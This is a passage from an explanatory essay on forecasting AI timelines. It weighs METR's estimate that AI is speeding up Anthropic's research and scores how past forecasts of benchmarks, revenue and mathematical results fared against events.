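Three people who share a model and a blog differ by more than two years in their median forecasts and by forty years at the late end. Much of the gap comes from how far each trusts the model. Kokotajlo moved its answer only a month earlier, to allow for how the *AI 2027* scenario was faring. Halstead thought 70% by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which had a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone. He chose 2030 instead, and thinks that choice now looks better.

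Someone who finds all three plausible can average their probabilities. For January 2030 these are just under 90%, 60% and 50%, which average about two in three. Averaging the dates instead gives a median of December 2028 but loses the long tails.

### When agreement is weak evidence

All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident, noting that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are unrelated, but there are several reasons to think these errors are related.

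The three series describe the same few companies over the same few years. If 2025 and 2026 were unusually good years, perhaps because companies found a new training method whose gains will run out, then task lengths, reported speed-ups and revenue would all have grown faster than their long-run trend for the same reason. The group also fed each anchor into the same model of how computing power and research effort turn into progress, so an error there would shift all three dates together. The same people chose the inputs, and they already had a rough idea of when they expected an automated coder. They acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and said they had tried not to look at results while choosing, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before setting his own numbers.

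A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each anchor's date has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of 12 ÷ √3, or about 7 months. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is

12 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3) ≈ 11 months

so adding two more anchors has barely helped. Nobody has measured the correlation, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But a method based on different years or different industries would test the forecast better than a fourth AI trend would, even if it were cruder.

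### METR at Anthropic

In November the group found an anchor it hadn't used before. METR had been trying to measure directly whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

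The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

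Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

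The group now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a different milestone from the automated coder, and probably a harder one because research also requires deciding what to try, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable on one chart. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher had been around the end of 2028. In less than three months, his forecast moved about a year earlier, and Lifland's probably moved more than two years earlier, since he hadn't expected even the automated coder until 2030.

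The group reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
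| Keep only the runs of the August model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement has the same weakness as the agreement among the August anchors. The last row also depends on the forecaster's other assumptions. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower growth than in most of the matching runs.

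### Objections to resting on that report

Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. Suppose that METR's method would produce such a high figure 80% of the time if the true speed-up were 1.7 or more, and 20% of the time if it were lower. Someone who began at 4% should then end at

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

and would get to 40% if the method gave a false alarm only 5% of the time. To go much higher, a forecaster has to decide that the original 4% was a mistake. Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong, though they couldn't establish why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the mistake came earlier, and hardly moved in response to METR's report. Six weeks before it came out, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for one of its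 models. Others had expected much less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. It isn't obvious whether the redacted evidence would strengthen or weaken the public case, though Mowshowitz thinks it would strengthen it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements from August. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private estimate was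 just under 2 and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is a reason to trust METR's access more than the company's summaries, but it also shows how much such comparisons can depend on rounding.

Readers can check the index a little better. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This is still an acceleration, but a jump from a bigger model doesn't repeat every few months, so a forecaster who treats it as part of the trend will extend the line too steeply. Unreleased models are the main evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz says that the public models could support that explanation, but that adding the internal ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules it out.

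The result may also be specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, AI's share of the speed-up is only about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising under the August model. The forecast of 2027 depends heavily on whether the reference class is one company or the whole industry.

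The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's capability report of 20 November that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. A superhuman AI researcher must do both kinds of task well, so the index's data could be right about the pace so far and still mislead about when AI can replace the people who choose the experiments.

Even people who accept the 2x figure draw different conclusions from it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that such an extrapolation combines. He considers the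 report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. More research labour has roughly doubled the pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest version of the view that chips are the bottleneck. He thinks the more plausible version was always that the shortage would come later.

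## How forecasts from each starting point have fared

Nobody can yet say whose date for AGI is right, but most arguments about timelines also imply earlier milestones, such as a test score or a level of revenue by a certain year. Many people wrote down such predictions between 2022 and 2026, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Scoring a forecast before its final date

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how the group tests and updates its own scenario. The group writes a detailed scenario with dates, then later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, it estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates to match. For example, if a milestone arrives 16 months after publication instead of the predicted 12, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. A milestone the scenario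 puts three years away should then take about four.

Forecasts from other starting points can also be scored if they imply something that can be checked soon. Someone who extends METR's trend can name the time horizon they expect next June. Someone who compares AI to electricity can say how much productivity growth would surprise them next year. Davidson's formula is much harder to score because its main near-term implication is that AGI probably won't arrive next year, which nearly everyone already believes.

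The form of the question also matters. Some questions fix a date and ask for a value, such as the best score on a test at the end of 2025. Others fix an event and ask for its date, such as when AI will win a gold medal in mathematics. Fixed-date questions are the fairer test because the forecasts can be checked on schedule, whether they were too high or too low. A forecast that an event will happen in 2050 can be checked by 2026 only if the event comes early. So even if forecasters' dates were right on average, the first events to occur would mostly be ones they had placed too late.

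### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The other 89 were experts on AI or on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams for four months and were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

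By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
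| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. All four results in the table depended on how fast language models would improve. If they amount to a single surprise, the fairer comparison is between the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 2.5. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the probabilities in each column would give a ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. Across all 38 questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

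*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI systems all failed the hardest olympiad problem in 2025, but several got every problem right in July 2026.

The teams' written reasons give some idea of their starting points. In Hadshar's summary, people arguing for early AGI cited impressive recent progress, while others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view. Some also doubted that models would keep improving predictably as developers made them larger. These arguments were about the date of AGI, so they are only indirect evidence of what people had in mind when they forecast MATH scores. Still, the longer view was clearly one of the starting points, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it for the AI questions.

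The same people erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, which they would not have done if they were simply pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

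Individual participants also failed to beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

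### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

AI progress quickly exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. But the test was small, and one commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while earlier models had already solved three between them.

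The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon had the same problem. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend for the 50% horizon. Panelists may not have had this trend in mind, but their forecast did not allow for the faster pace since 2024.

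Panelists have since come to expect larger effects from AI. Among the 264 who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, AI's expected importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Level 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. In effect, the panel was choosing between two of the usual comparisons for AI and moving slowly from electricity towards agriculture.

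The panel's median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The question defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. But the question resolves only when a majority of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the AI effect could delay the resolution even if the technology arrives when forecast. Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after an error in how it had presented one.

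### What forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey that asked mostly about fixed dates. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
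|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters were not typical of AI experts. Most had come to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They also had some help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers eventually updated the starting figures.

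A few dozen respondents published their reasons, which help explain the misses on Cybench and SWE-bench. On Cybench, respondents noted that the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend in scores. Many also thought companies would hesitate to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some argued that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range until the benchmark saturates, so they predicted something near 90%. The best score was about 81%, although 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Forecasting from the usual shape of a benchmark curve is also an outside view, and here it overestimated the pace of progress.

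Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the XPT, short-run accuracy likewise had no significant relation to beliefs about long-run risk. We therefore can't use people's records on benchmark forecasts to decide whose AGI date to believe. One reason is that people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose AGI dates differ mainly because Erdil thinks benchmarks reveal less about how close AGI is.

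### The mathematics nobody expected

In October, Benjamin Todd, who has also been a LEAP panelist, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Someone who read the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have forecast well.

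Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. In August 2025 Todd estimated that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than what AI Digest's respondents had already predicted for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the long-run rate, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. Second, when a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been treating it more like a step from 10% to 12%.

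On the log-odds scale used earlier for ImageNet, the best FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 between late 2024, when it was 2%, and a year later, when it was 40.7%. Nine more months at that rate would have taken it to about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started a few weeks later, from o3's 24%, would have measured a gain of only 0.8 during 2025 and predicted about 55%. At the end of 2025, the same method could therefore have produced a forecast that was nearly right or one that was far too low, depending on the starting score.

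FrontierMath is almost saturated, but its successor, a set of 49 unsolved problems collected by the same makers, leaves much more room for progress. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had contributed to solving ten of these problems, five of them without human help. The ten included six of the 22 problems rated moderately interesting and one of the three rated as breakthroughs.

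Forecasters expected unsolved problems to take much longer. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, recalls that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026.

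Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning researchers' answers into a single year takes several judgment calls. Different choices could move the 2054 forecast by some years, but they seem unlikely to close a 28-year gap. The forecast can be scored this soon only because the event came early, but that alone can't explain such a large miss.

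Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which is a claim about how AI works rather than a base rate. The researchers who forecast 2054 may have thought the same, or may have reasoned from how long mathematicians had already spent on such problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

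### Revenue, output and jobs

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, including those with the most aggressive views of the technology. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest rate of income scaled to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

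The pattern continued in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies at the end of 2026 may, for once, prove too high.

A verdict on a revenue forecast can become outdated within months. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind the path in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay had sketched a revenue rate of about $100 billion, while the scorecard used spring reports of about $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The essay's investment forecast was too low. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) compares its projection of $520 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026 with an expected $650 to $700 billion.

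Forecasts about the wider economy did much better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Productivity growth in 2026 has also been ordinary. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, only a little above the 4% that most forecasters expected. Public concern was lower than expected, with about 0.6% of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, compared with the 2% that AI Digest's respondents had forecast.

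These results are compatible with the misses on revenue. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one percent of the American economy, so AI companies' sales can double several times before they make much difference to national output. Output is also easier to forecast, because GDP growth in rich countries rarely changes much from one year to the next, and the XPT showed that a rule of "no change" does well on slow-moving quantities. Someone who took electricity as a model and someone who expected explosive growth in the 2030s would both have forecast small effects by 2026.

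Patel says models get more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except that AI revenue grew faster than either group had forecast.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is one of the best forecasts to score because it gives many dated numbers and its authors have repeatedly checked them against events. It describes the course they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they expected actual progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario.

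In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had slightly beaten the prediction, at $20 billion against $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the project averaged within categories first, which gave the 65% figure. Taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

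In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. By then, they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from the change in what they counted. If progress stayed at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

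The scenario's narrative was only partly accurate. It was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. In the scenario, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors saw no sign of that. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they judged the actual lead at the end of 2025 to be at most two months. They said their largest error was about public attention to AI.

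The scenario underestimated how fast revenue would grow. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

In August the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was far behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead. It went from clearly late to clearly early in three months, largely because of a new way of measuring it, so it can't yet support a precise estimate of the scenario's pace.

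### "Forecasters were too slow" as a reference class

Forecasters were too slow on the olympiad, on FrontierMath, on revenue and on the Millennium problems. These misses could be treated as a new base rate, which would imply that current forecasts are probably too slow as well. Forecasts about forecasting itself give a smaller example. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two. Cowen looks right, since AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters by July 2026 on the benchmark built to test this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead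 of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be significant, whereas professionals had won clearly up to mid-2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

This class has the same faults as the others. Its members all come from a period of about four years, and they mostly depend on the same few companies and the same series of improvements in training methods. As with the four XPT results, the many misses may therefore amount to only one independent miss.

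How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly strong reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, and had thought that 50% time horizons might reach eight hours by August. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. The AI 2027 group's timelines also got longer during 2025. Someone reviewing forecasts that autumn might well have concluded that people with short timelines had expected progress too soon, as critics had concluded about the AI researchers of the 1960s.

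The errors also differ too much in size and kind to average into a single correction for AGI dates. Forecast dates were about 28 years too late for the Millennium problems and more than three years too late for FrontierMath. Revenue forecasts were too low by a factor of two, SWE-bench forecasts were seven points too high, and GDP forecasts were about right.

Forecasters have already reacted. LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations, and Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025. Taking a few more years off a forecast that already reflects the faster trend would count the same evidence twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this kind of overreaction is under way. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings at Anthropic, but objects that they concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the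 next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts in every field, because they expect a shortage of data from outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence on that step.

A related response is to trust the people who were right. Matthews, a former journalist who dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015, now gives much more weight to the community that took them seriously. Matthews calls this a blunt heuristic, notes how much the community's members disagree, and still doubts their more extreme forecasts. That seems a fair use of the record. It is a good reason to hear out their surprising arguments, but their AGI dates differ by decades, so a reader who trusts them must still decide which of them to believe.
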